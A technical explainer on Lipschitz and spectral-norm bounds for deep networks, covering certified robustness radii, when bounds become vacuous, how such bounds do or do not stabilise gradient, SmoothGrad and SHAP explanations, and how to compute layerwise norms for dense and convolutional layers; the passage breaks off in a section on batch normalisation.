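# Layerwise Lipschitz and spectral-norm constraints in deep networks: stable predictions, stable explanations and bounds that loosen with depth

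## What Lipschitz bounds and layer norms measure

A deep neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, passes it through a chain of layers and returns another list, perhaps one score for each kind of object the photograph might show. A Lipschitz bound limits how far the output can move when the input moves by a given amount. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the condition to the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, who first wrote it down in 1864 in a study of Fourier series. It came into deep learning about 150 years later, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, calculated how much each layer of AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the day, could magnify a small change. They had found that AlexNet classified photographs as ostriches after changes too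 small for a person to see.

People who rely on a network usually want its predictions to stay stable under changes of that size. Many also want the explanation of a prediction to stay stable, which is a separate requirement.

### The Lipschitz constant and the Jacobian

Let $f$ be a network with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs, and measure distances in the ordinary Euclidean way. Its Lipschitz constant is the smallest number $L$ for which

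$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\| \quad \text{for all inputs } x \text{ and } y.$$

A Lipschitz bound is a proven upper bound on $L$. A local Lipschitz constant is defined like $L$, except that $x$ and $y$ must both lie in a given region, so it never exceeds the global constant and can be much smaller. The function $x^2$ has no global Lipschitz constant because its slope grows without limit, but its local constant between 0 and 1 is 2.

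For a differentiable function there is another way to get at $L$. The Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs at the point $x$, and for a small step $v$ the output changes by roughly $J(x)v$. What matters is how much longer that vector can be than $v$. The spectral norm of a matrix, written $\|A\|_2$, is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector, and it equals the largest singular value. Take

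$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^\top A=\begin{pmatrix}25&20\\20&25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $A^\top A$ are 45 and 5, and the singular values of $A$ are their square roots, about 6.71 and 2.24. $A$ maps $(1,1)$ to $(3,9)$, which is about 6.71 times as long, and $(1,-1)$ to $(3,-1)$, which is about 2.24 times as long. The spectral norm is the larger singular value, about 6.71. This is larger than any entry of the matrix, so using the largest weight as an estimate would give too low a figure.

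The Lipschitz constant of $f$ is the largest spectral norm its Jacobian takes at any input (strictly, the supremum). It cannot be less: at any $x$, a tiny step in the direction that $J(x)$ stretches most moves the output by $\|J(x)\|_2$ times the length of the step. Nor can it be more. Walk in a straight line from $x$ to $y$ and add up the changes in the output on the way:

$$f(y)-f(x)=\int_0^1 J\big(x+t(y-x)\big)\,(y-x)\,dt.$$

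The norm of the integrand is at most the largest Jacobian norm times $\|y-x\|$, so the norm of the integral is too. The line segment from $x$ to $y$ has to stay inside the region under study, which is why Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, require a convex domain for the equality. A ball around an input is convex, so the result holds there.

Most networks are not differentiable everywhere. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a kink at zero. But a Lipschitz function is differentiable at almost every point, and the supremum over those points still gives the constant, as Scaman and Virmaux (2018) state in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*. They also proved that computing $L$ exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. Searching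 for inputs where the Jacobian is large gives only a lower bound on $L$, which cannot support a guarantee, so researchers look for upper bounds instead.

### Multiplying the layers

The usual upper bound needs only the weights. Consider a feed-forward network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_K$, bias vectors $b_1,\dots,b_K$ and an activation function $\rho$ between layers:

$$f(x)=W_K\,\rho\big(W_{K-1}\cdots\rho(W_1x+b_1)\cdots+b_{K-1}\big)+b_K.$$

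If $\rho$ is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its own Lipschitz constant is at most 1, then

$$L \le \|W_1\|_2\,\|W_2\|_2\cdots\|W_K\|_2.$$

This is the layerwise product bound. It holds because each layer limits how much the distance between two inputs can grow. The first matrix multiplies that distance by at most $\|W_1\|_2$, and adding the same bias to both leaves it unchanged. ReLU never increases the distance, and the second matrix multiplies it by at most $\|W_2\|_2$, and so on to the last layer. The same argument covers convolutional layers, because a convolution is also a linear map and has a spectral norm.

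The condition on $\rho$ is worth checking in practice. ReLU and tanh have Lipschitz constant 1 and the sigmoid has 1/4, but Luo and colleagues put the popular GELU at about 1.13 and Swish at about 1.1. For a GELU network, the product of weight norms alone is therefore not a guaranteed bound. Each activation layer multiplies the bound by another 1.13, so twelve layers multiply it by about 4.3.

Szegedy and colleagues computed the layer bounds for AlexNet: 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. The product of these bounds is about 793,000, excluding the normalisation layers, which have their own factors. These eight layers would together magnify a small change that much only if the direction each layer stretches most arrived at the next layer as the direction that layer stretches most, and in trained networks this mostly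 doesn't happen. As Szegedy and colleagues noted, a small bound rules out adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause an error), but a large one does not show that any exist.

### From a bound to a certified radius

A classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose the highest score at $x$ belongs to class $c$, and call its lead over the runner-up the margin:

$$M(x)=f_c(x)-\max_{j\ne c}f_j(x).$$

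Now add a perturbation $\delta$. The whole vector of scores moves by at most $L\|\delta\|$. The gap between $f_c$ and any rival $f_j$ shrinks fastest when the movement goes equally into lowering $f_c$ and raising $f_j$. Each then changes by $L\|\delta\|/\sqrt2$, and the gap closes by $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{M(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

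The right-hand side is a certified radius, a distance within which the prediction provably stays the same. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved the result in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. Any valid upper bound can replace $L$, but a looser bound gives a smaller radius. A local constant also works if the radius stays inside the region where that constant holds. The scores should be those before the final softmax, which turns them into probabilities. For perturbations measured in other $\ell_p$ norms, Luo and colleagues replace $\sqrt2$ with $2^{1-1/p}$. If the size of a perturbation is its largest change to any one input value ($p=\infty$), the factor is 2, and $L$ must also be defined for that norm.

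Here is a case with numbers. Many papers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, report results at a radius of 36/255, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. For a network with $L=1$, the margin this requires is

$$\sqrt2\times\frac{36}{255}\approx 1.414\times0.141\approx0.2.$$

The radius is partly arbitrary. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong et al., 2018) uses the conversion $\epsilon_2=\sqrt{d/\pi}\,\epsilon_\infty$ to get a Euclidean ball with about the same volume as the set of images in which no value changes by more than 2/255. This gives 36/255 if $d$ is 1,024, the number of pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, although the input has 3,072 values because each pixel has three colour values. The perturbation is small in any case, since spreading it evenly over all 3,072 values changes each by about two-thirds of one brightness level out of 255.

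Judging stability from a margin requires knowing $L$. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two classifiers. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, fifty times what the example above calls for, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. Any valid Lipschitz bound for that network must therefore be at least about 100. The other classifier was a 1-Lipschitz network, built so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 whatever parameters it learns. Its certified radius at the same image was about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

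To judge a classifier over a whole test set, researchers report certified robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least a stated size. The measure includes correctness because a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, and a network can give the same wrong answer throughout a large ball around an input. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, reported 72.16% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 58.26% certified robust accuracy at 36/255 for a 1-Lipschitz network, scores that are now long out of date. On about 14% of the test images, the network was right but its margin was below 0.2, too small for a certificate at that radius. Some of those images were probably safe anyway, because accuracy under a strong gradient-based attack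 fell only to 64.12%. The true robust accuracy at that radius lies between 58.26% and 64.12%.

### When a valid bound is vacuous

A correct bound can still be vacuous for a given purpose, meaning that the resulting guarantee covers no perturbation that matters for that purpose. For example, if the only known upper bound on $L$ is 793,000, certifying a radius of 36/255 would require a margin of about 158,000.

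Tsuzuku and colleagues give a less extreme case. For an ordinarily trained network that reads handwritten digits, their bound certified a median radius of 0.012, while their attack needed a median perturbation of 0.97 to fool the same network. A radius of 0.012 does not cover even the rounding from storing a 784-pixel digit image at 256 brightness levels, which can shift every pixel by half a level, a total distance of up to 0.055. But a fault that makes one pixel flicker by three levels moves the image by less than 0.012, so the bound is good enough for an engineer worried only about that fault.

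The size of $L$ alone does not show whether a network is robust. Multiplying the last layer by 1,000 multiplies both $L$ and every margin by 1,000, so the certified radii do not change. Brau and colleagues warn that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to the margin can have certified radii that are correct but close to zero. Anyone who reports a Lipschitz constant as evidence of robustness should also report the margins or the radii.

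### Attributions

An attribution explains a prediction by scoring how much each input feature contributed to it. For an image, the scores form a heat map over the pixels. Three attribution methods recur in work on the stability of explanations, and all three use gradients.

The simplest explanation of a prediction is the input gradient, $\partial f_c(x)/\partial x$, the rate at which the score of class $c$ changes as each pixel changes. It is exact and takes little compute, but it describes only the immediate neighbourhood of $x$. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this limitation with a one-input network, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the network's only input gets no credit for the output.

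Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the input with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of a signal, often a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies by the distance each feature has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the attribution is $2\times\tfrac12=1$, which equals the whole change in the output. The attributions always add up to $f_c(x)-f_c(x')$, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral.

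Several sets of axioms single out Integrated Gradients as the only method that satisfies them, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each such result fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The baseline is also a choice, and it affects the attributions. With a black baseline, a black ball on a white background gets an attribution of exactly zero, because $x_i-x_i'$ is zero at every pixel of the ball.

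SmoothGrad starts from a different complaint, that gradient maps are noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, add random Gaussian noise to the input, compute the gradient map, repeat this $n$ times and take the average:

$$\mathrm{SG}(x)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f_c(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x},\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

They got the clearest maps with noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little further change beyond 50 samples. They judged this by eye because there was no accepted way to score a map.

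Their reason for averaging also shows why stability matters. They moved an image along a segment so short that its two ends look identical to a person. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives at a single pixel changed a great deal. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives the same reason for smoothing its own maps. One use Sundararajan and colleagues have in mind is medical diagnosis, where the network names a condition and highlights the part of the scan behind its finding so that a doctor can weigh it. If a second scan that looks the same gets the same diagnosis but a different highlighted region, the doctor can't tell which map to check against the anatomy. If chance variation can change the map, someone could also change it deliberately.

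An unstable map is not necessarily wrong. Smilkov and colleagues left open whether the noise accurately reflects how the network decides or is an artefact of using raw gradients. Averaging steadies the map in either case but does not change the network. They also tried adding noise to the training images, which changes the network and made the maps cleaner, and they suggested penalising large derivatives during training.

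## What a bound on predictions implies for explanations

A Lipschitz bound limits how much a network's outputs can change between nearby inputs, but it does not limit how abruptly the gradient can change. A network with a small, proven Lipschitz constant can therefore give opposite gradient explanations for two inputs that nobody could tell apart. The bound does provide some stability for explanations that depend only on outputs or that average gradients over a neighbourhood.

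### Why gradients escape the bound

The function $f(x)=\sin(kx)/k$ has derivative $\cos(kx)$, which lies between $-1$ and $1$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1 whatever the value of $k$. The gradient is 1 at $x=0$ and $-1$ at $x=\pi/k$. With $k=1{,}000$, these two inputs are about 0.003 apart and the output is zero at both, but according to the gradient, raising the input increases the output at the first point and decreases it at the second.

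The bound limits the length of the gradient. For a single output score, $\|\nabla f(x)\|\le L$ wherever the gradient exists, so two gradients never differ by more than $2L$, but they can differ by that much over any distance, however short. Limiting how fast the gradient changes requires a second constant, the Lipschitz constant of the gradient itself, or curvature for short. For example, $\sin(kx)/k$ has $L=1$ for every $k>0$, but its curvature is $k$, which can be arbitrarily large.

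Published theorems have blurred the distinction between bounding a model's output and bounding its gradient. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) states that if a model is locally $L$-Lipschitz, the Lipschitz constant of its gradient map is at most proportional to $L$. The proof arrives at $2L/\|x-x^*\|$, where $x^*$ is the nearby input at which the gradient changes fastest relative to distance. That distance can be arbitrarily small, and $\sin(kx)$ with large $k$ is a counterexample to the theorem. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) derives a stability bound by assuming that the explanation is a Lipschitz function of the model's output. But a gradient is not a function of the output. For example, $\sin(kx)$ has the same output at 0 and $\pi/k$ but opposite gradients.

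ReLU networks are worse than the sine. The inputs that switch on the same set of ReLU units form a region, and within each region the network is linear, so its gradient is constant. The gradient usually jumps at the border between two regions. A simple example is $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which has $L=1$. Its gradient is $-1$ at $-h$ and $1$ at $h$, a change of 2 over a distance of $2h$. The ratio, $1/h$, grows without limit as $h$ shrinks, so the curvature has no finite bound. Lowering $L$ makes the jumps smaller but doesn't remove them. However, the gradient does not change before the nearest border, and Wang and colleagues point to a training method that pushes the borders away from the training points.

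The effect occurs in ordinary image classifiers. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, searched for a small change to a photograph of a dog that would alter the gradient map as much as possible. The original and altered photographs look almost the same, and the network classified both as a bull mastiff, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but their gradient maps are very different.

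### The total of an Integrated Gradients map

By completeness, Integrated Gradients scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$. If the baseline $x'$ stays fixed and the input moves from $x$ to $y$, the total changes by $f(y)-f(x)$, which has absolute value at most $L\|y-x\|$. The total therefore has the same Lipschitz bound as the prediction.

A Lipschitz bound on the prediction limits how much the total of the attribution scores can change between nearby inputs, but not how much the individual scores can change. Consider $f(x_1,x_2)=\sin\big(k(x_1-x_2)\big)/k$, which has a Lipschitz constant of $\sqrt2$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$. At the input $(1,1)$ the two scores are $1$ and $-1$. At $(1+\pi/k,\,1)$, which is close to the first input when $k$ is large, both are zero. The total is zero at both inputs, which is consistent with the bound, but the individual scores have changed completely. People look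 at a heat map to see which features matter, so a guarantee on the total is of little use to them.

### A bound for SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad averages a network's gradients over Gaussian noise added to the input, which turns a bound on the outputs into a bound on the explanation. Work on predictions uses the same kind of averaging. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves that averaging any function with values between 0 and 1 over Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 gives a function with Lipschitz constant at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, even if the original function jumps.

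Let $f$ be a single score with Lipschitz constant at most $L$, and let $\mathrm{SG}(x)=\mathbb E[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)]$ be the exact average over noise $\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$. Choose any unit vector $u$ and write $g(z)=u\cdot\nabla f(z)$ for the slope of $f$ in that direction. The slope exists at almost every $z$, and its size is at most $L$. With $p$ for the density of the noise,

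$$u\cdot\mathrm{SG}(x)=\int g(z)\,p(z-x)\,dz.$$

Here $x$ appears only inside the Gaussian density, which is smooth, so the integral has a derivative even where $g$ jumps. In the direction of a unit vector $v$ the derivative is

$$\int g(z)\,\frac{v\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2}\,p(z-x)\,dz=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\big[g(x+\varepsilon)\,(v\cdot\varepsilon)\big].$$

Because $|g|\le L$, this is at most $L\,\mathbb E|v\cdot\varepsilon|/\sigma^2$ in size. The quantity $v\cdot\varepsilon$ is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and its average absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. The argument works for every $u$ and $v$, so

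$$\|\mathrm{SG}(x)-\mathrm{SG}(y)\|\le\frac{L}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\|x-y\|.$$

No smaller constant works for all functions, because $|x|$ attains this one at zero. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) gives the constant as $L/(2\sigma)$, which is too small. The proof loses a factor of 2 when it converts an integral into a total variation distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Restoring the factor gives $L/\sigma$, which is valid but about 25% looser than the bound above.

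For $L=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the constant is about 8, so moving the input by 0.01 can change the SmoothGrad map by at most 0.08. That is small for a map of length 1, the maximum, but enough to reverse a map of length 0.05. At 36/255, the usual radius for certifying CIFAR-10 predictions, the bound allows a change of 1.13, which is more than the map's maximum length. A 1-Lipschitz network can therefore have a certified prediction at that radius while the bound guarantees almost nothing about its explanation.

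If the only available bound on $L$ is vacuous, such as the 793,000 from AlexNet's layers, the SmoothGrad constant becomes about 6.3 million. Wang and colleagues prove a different bound that does not involve $L$. If the output never exceeds $F$ in absolute value, the constant is at most $2F/\sigma^2$. For a probability, $F=1$ and the bound is 200 at the same noise level. Subtracting ½ from the probability leaves every gradient unchanged and reduces $F$ to ½, so the bound falls to 100. The bound based on $L$ is smaller only when $L$ is provably below about 12.5. The bound of 100 holds for any network that outputs a probability, however deep, but it is still weak because a step of 0.01 could change the map by 1, when the map's length is never more than about 4.

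Both bounds apply to the exact average, but software estimates it from a finite number of noise samples. With $n$ samples, the root-mean-square error of the map is at most $L/\sqrt n$. For $L=1$ and 50 samples, this limit is 0.14, so two runs on the same image could differ by more than the 0.08 that the bound allows for a step of 0.01. Agarwal and colleagues also find that the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, although their experiments needed far fewer samples than the theory requires.

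Smoothing also changes which function the map explains. Wang and colleagues show that a network's SmoothGrad map is exactly the gradient of the network blurred by Gaussian noise. Blurring $\sin(kx)/k$ multiplies it by $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$, which is effectively zero for $k=1{,}000$ and $\sigma=0.1$, so the smoothed map indicates that the input has no influence. That is fair at the scale of the noise, because the output always stays between $-0.001$ and $0.001$, but it hides the reversal in the exact gradient. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) treats the choice of noise level as a trade-off between stability and fidelity, though its proofs concern changes to the network's weights.

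### Explainers that remove features

Many explainers work without gradients, by removing features from the input, for instance by replacing them with baseline values, and measuring the output. SHAP scores a feature by how much the prediction changes when that feature is added to a set of others, averaged over all such sets with weights from game theory. RISE averages the prediction over random masks that keep the feature. Simpler methods, including CXPlain, remove one feature at a time and record the difference.

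All of these scores depend only on the network's outputs, so its Lipschitz constant $L$ applies directly. Each term in a SHAP score is a difference between two outputs. Moving the input from $x$ to $y$ changes each output by at most $L\|x-y\|$ and each difference by at most twice that. The weights sum to 1, so each score changes by at most $2L\|x-y\|$. Over $d$ features, the vector of scores changes by at most $2\sqrt d\,L\|x-y\|$. RISE uses one output per term where SHAP uses two, which halves the constant to $\sqrt d\,L$.

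In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) prove these bounds and point out that removal-based explanations need a Lipschitz model, whereas gradient-based ones need a model with a Lipschitz gradient. They also found that Shapley scores changed less under input changes when they trained networks with stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights and so encourages a smaller Lipschitz constant.

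Their constants depend on how the explainer fills in the missing features. If it uses baseline values, or draws values from the data without regard to the remaining features, the network's own $L$ still applies. If it instead draws realistic values given the remaining features, the distribution of those values shifts with the input, and $L$ grows to $L+2BM$, where $B$ is the largest absolute output and $M$ limits how fast the distribution changes. The explanation can then change quickly because of the data, even when the network's output changes slowly. For example, two standardised Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.99 have $M\approx5$, so for a network with $L=1$ and $B=1$, the constant rises from 1 to about 11.

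Lin and colleagues describe their bounds as overly conservative in many cases, partly because of the factor $\sqrt d$. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the constant for SHAP is about $111L$. The bound for a single score avoids that factor but is also loose. With $L=1$ and a perturbation of 36/255, the bound allows one pixel value's score to change by up to 0.28, even though all 3,072 scores add up only to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction.

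Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, replace the worst case with a probability. They define the astuteness of an explainer $\phi$ as

$$A_{r,\lambda}=\Pr\big[\,\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|\le\lambda\|x-x'\|\;\big|\;\|x-x'\|\le r\,\big],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are random inputs from the data. An astuteness of 1 means that nearby inputs practically always get similar explanations. Their condition on the network has the same form: it is probabilistically Lipschitz if, for random pairs within $r$ of each other, the outputs differ by at most $L$ times the distance with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For SHAP they then prove an astuteness of at least $1-\beta$ at $\lambda=2\sqrt d\,L$, with $\beta\ge\alpha$.

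The gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ matters because SHAP runs the network on inputs with features missing. A network whose output changes slowly between real photographs may change quickly between photographs with half their pixels blacked out. Khan and colleagues show that $\beta$ approaches $\alpha$ only under an assumption about how rarely such masked inputs occur. Their proof for RISE covers only $\alpha=0$, which is an ordinary Lipschitz bound.

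In the experiments, a four-layer network was trained with a strong, a weak and no Lipschitz constraint. The stronger the constraint, the smaller the value of $\lambda$ at which SHAP, RISE and CXPlain reached an astuteness of 1. The predicted lower bounds held but were loose. For the four-layer network on CIFAR-10, measured astuteness exceeded the bound by an average of 0.35 for SHAP and 0.22 for RISE, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants are also a poor guide for choosing an explainer, since RISE has the smallest constant but was consistently the least astute of the three.

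This is evidence about typical pairs of inputs. Khan and colleagues tested the lower bounds with $r$ set to the median distance between training points, so about half of all pairs counted as nearby. An attacker looks for the rare pair that breaks the rule, and such a pair can exist even when astuteness is high.

### Stability as a requirement, and the case against it

The idea of holding explanations to a Lipschitz condition goes back to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. They measure the instability of an explainer at an input $x$ by the largest ratio in a small ball around it:

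$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

The measure is local because there is no reason to expect very different inputs to share an explanation. It has no threshold for an acceptable value and is used only to compare methods. The maximum is estimated by searching, so the true value may be higher.

Explainers that perturb the input were generally less stable than gradient-based ones in these tests. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs at perturbed copies of the input, was among the least stable. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a version of LIME for continuous features gives the same scores as SmoothGrad on average, and so has the same stability bound. The standard version for tabular data sorts each feature's values into bins. Khan and colleagues point out that two inputs on either side of a bin edge can get completely different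 explanations, however smooth the network is.

Later work turned the measure into a condition that explanations should meet. In a second paper, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) list stability alongside explicitness and faithfulness, and train networks whose explanations are coefficients that vary slowly around each input. Sengupta and colleagues make a local Lipschitz condition the first of their four axioms for reliable explanations.

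One objection to requiring stable explanations is that an explanation should change when the model's reasoning does. *ExSum* (2022) states, "Robustness generally conflicts with correctness." Its example is a decision tree that first checks whether the second feature is above or below 3. Inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, where the tree may use entirely different features. If it does, a correct explainer should give very different explanations for these nearly identical inputs, which a stable explainer can't do.

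An explainer can also be stable without being informative. Sengupta and colleagues tested one that returns the same scores for every input and found it perfectly stable, but a linear model trained on its top-ranked features explained none of the variation in the target. Gradient times input scored only 0.21 out of 1 for stability over time, yet its top-ranked features explained 87% of the variation. These results make it hard to accept the argument in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones, unless a separate test first rules out uninformative explanations.

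One proposed compromise is to penalise an explanation only when it changes and the model does not. *There is More to Attention* (2025) uses a metric of this kind, called Local Surrogate Stability. It does not penalise a changed explanation for the decision tree when the two branches give different outputs. But the sine function's output barely moves while its slope reverses, so a metric that compares outputs would count the gradient explanation as unstable even though it gives the slope exactly.

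Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the choice between an exact explanation and a stable one depends on what the explanation is for. Someone debugging a network needs to see its erratic behaviour, so the exact gradient is better even if it jumps. Someone using the network to learn about a disease needs to know which features it relies on consistently, so the explanation may have to be steadier than the network itself. An explanation can be both exact and stable only if the network's gradient changes slowly. This requires bounded curvature, which a ReLU network lacks however small its Lipschitz constant is.

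## Computing the layerwise bound and testing whether it is vacuous

A guarantee for a prediction, a SmoothGrad map or a SHAP score needs a proven numerical bound on $L$. For most feed-forward and convolutional networks, we can compute one by multiplying a factor from each layer, with a few extra rules where the network branches. This layerwise product bound may be vacuous, so it still needs testing.

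### Dense layers

A dense layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, so its factor is $\|W\|_2$. A singular value decomposition gives this number directly. Power iteration is cheaper, and it also works for layers whose matrix is too big to write down. It starts from a random unit vector $v_0$ and repeats

$$v_{k+1}=\frac{W^\top W v_k}{\|W^\top W v_k\|},\qquad \sigma_k=\|Wv_k\|.$$

Each multiplication by $W^\top W$ stretches $v_k$ most along the direction that $W$ stretches most, so $v_k$ turns towards it and $\sigma_k$ rises towards $\|W\|_2$. For the matrix with rows $(3,0)$ and $(4,5)$, starting from $(1,0)$, the first three estimates are 5, 6.672 and 6.7077. The true value is 6.7082.

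All three estimates are too low, as they always are when a run stops early. Because $v_k$ has length 1, $\|Wv_k\|$ cannot exceed the largest stretch. Small errors build up in the product, so if every estimate in a 50-layer network is 1% low, the product is about 40% low and is no longer a proven bound.

A run can settle on a singular value that is not the largest. *Depthwise Separable Convolutions Allow for Fast and Memory-Efficient Spectral Normalization* (Runkel, Etmann and colleagues, 2021) describes a common rule of stopping when $W^\top Wv$ and $\sigma^2v$ nearly agree. That shows $\sigma$ is close to a singular value, but not that it is close to the largest. For example, starting from $(1,-1)$ with the same small matrix gives 2.24 at every step and satisfies the rule exactly, even though 2.24 is not the largest singular value. A random start will almost never lie exactly in such a direction,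 but a start close to one delays convergence.

When the result has to be a proof, a full decomposition is the simplest remedy. The alternative is to add a correction to the estimate. Tsuzuku and colleagues write $R_k$ for the estimate of $\|W\|_2^2$ after $k$ steps and $\Delta_k=n(R_k-R_{k-1})$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to the layer. They prove that

$$\|W\|_2^2\le R_k+\tfrac12\Big(\Delta_k+\sqrt{\Delta_k(4R_k+\Delta_k)}\Big)$$

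with probability above $1-\sqrt{2/\pi}$, which is only about 20%, for one Gaussian starting vector. Independent starts raise the probability quickly: the largest corrected value from 31 starts fails less than once in a thousand times. The factor $n$ makes the correction demanding. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, keeping it to 1% of the squared norm means iterating until $R_k$ changes by only about two parts in 100 million per step, which is finer than single-precision arithmetic can resolve.

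### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer slides a small kernel across an image and applies the same weights at every position. This operation is linear, so it can be written as a matrix. For a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 56 × 56 image, that matrix has about 200,000 rows and 200,000 columns, although a 3 × 3 kernel holds only 36,864 weights.

The spectral norm of a convolutional layer generally differs from the spectral norm of its kernel reshaped into a small matrix with one row for each output channel. The small matrix describes how one patch of the image determines the outputs at one position, but patches overlap. When a 3 × 3 kernel moves one pixel at a time, most pixels belong to nine patches, so changing one pixel changes the output at nine positions.

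A 3 × 3 single-channel kernel of ones reshapes to a row of nine ones, which has norm 3. But on a uniform image, every output away from the edges is nine times the input, so on a large image the norm of the operation is close to 9. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove that the true norm is at least the reshaped norm and at most $\sqrt n$ times it, where $n$ here is the largest number of patches that share a pixel. The reshaped norm is therefore a lower bound, and for a 3 × 3 kernel it can be too small by a factor of 3. Over 16 such layers, the error could reach a factor of 43 million.

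The norm also depends on the size of the image. Runkel and colleagues point out that one kernel defines a different operator for each resolution and stride (the number of pixels the kernel moves at a time). With zeros beyond the signal's edges, the one-dimensional kernel $(1,1,1)$ has norm 2.62 on a signal of four values and 2.99 on a signal of 32. Anyone who moves a network to larger images should recompute the norms.

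Power iteration can estimate a convolution's spectral norm without building its matrix, by repeatedly applying the convolution and then its transpose. Tsuzuku and colleagues apply the transpose using automatic differentiation, by taking the gradient of $\tfrac12\|Wv\|^2$ with respect to $v$. The method works with any stride or padding, but it approaches the norm from below, as it does for dense layers.

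A Fourier transform gives the exact norm of a convolution that wraps around at the edges of the image. It splits the convolution's matrix into one small matrix for each spatial frequency, and the largest of their norms is the norm of the whole convolution. Most networks pad the image with zeros instead, so the wrapped value only approximates their norm. Runkel and colleagues give a valid upper bound for zero-padded layers that filter each channel separately. They extend the kernel with zeros to the size of the padded image and take the largest Fourier coefficient.

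A third approach needs only the kernel. Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024), in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, treat it as a four-dimensional array $K$ with height $h$ and width $w$. They define $\|K\|_\sigma$ as the largest absolute value that results from multiplying $K$ by a complex unit vector along each of its four dimensions, and prove that at stride 1

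$$\|K\|_\sigma\le\|\mathrm{Conv}\|_2\le\sqrt{hw}\,\|K\|_\sigma.$$

The upper bound holds at every image size and is at most $\sqrt{hw}$ times the true norm, so it is exact for 1 × 1 kernels. It gives 9 for the kernel of nine ones. For a 3 × 3 kernel with a single one in the middle, which copies the image, it gives 3 although the true norm is 1.

Here too an iterative method computes the norm, and it can stop at a local maximum, so Grishina and colleagues recommend several restarts. The older bound that they improve on reshapes the kernel into a matrix in four different ways, takes the smallest of the four spectral norms and multiplies it by $\sqrt{hw}$. This bound is looser, but it is easier to use in a proof because a standard decomposition can compute all four norms.

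### Normalisation, residual blocks and pooling

After training, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by the fixed number $\gamma/\sqrt{s^2+\epsilon}$ and adds a constant, where $\gamma$ is a learned scale, $s^2$ is the variance stored during training and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The layer's factor is the largest absolute value of this number over the channels. A channel with $\gamma=1$ and a stored variance of 0.01 is multiplied by about 10, so leaving these layers out can invalidate the bound.

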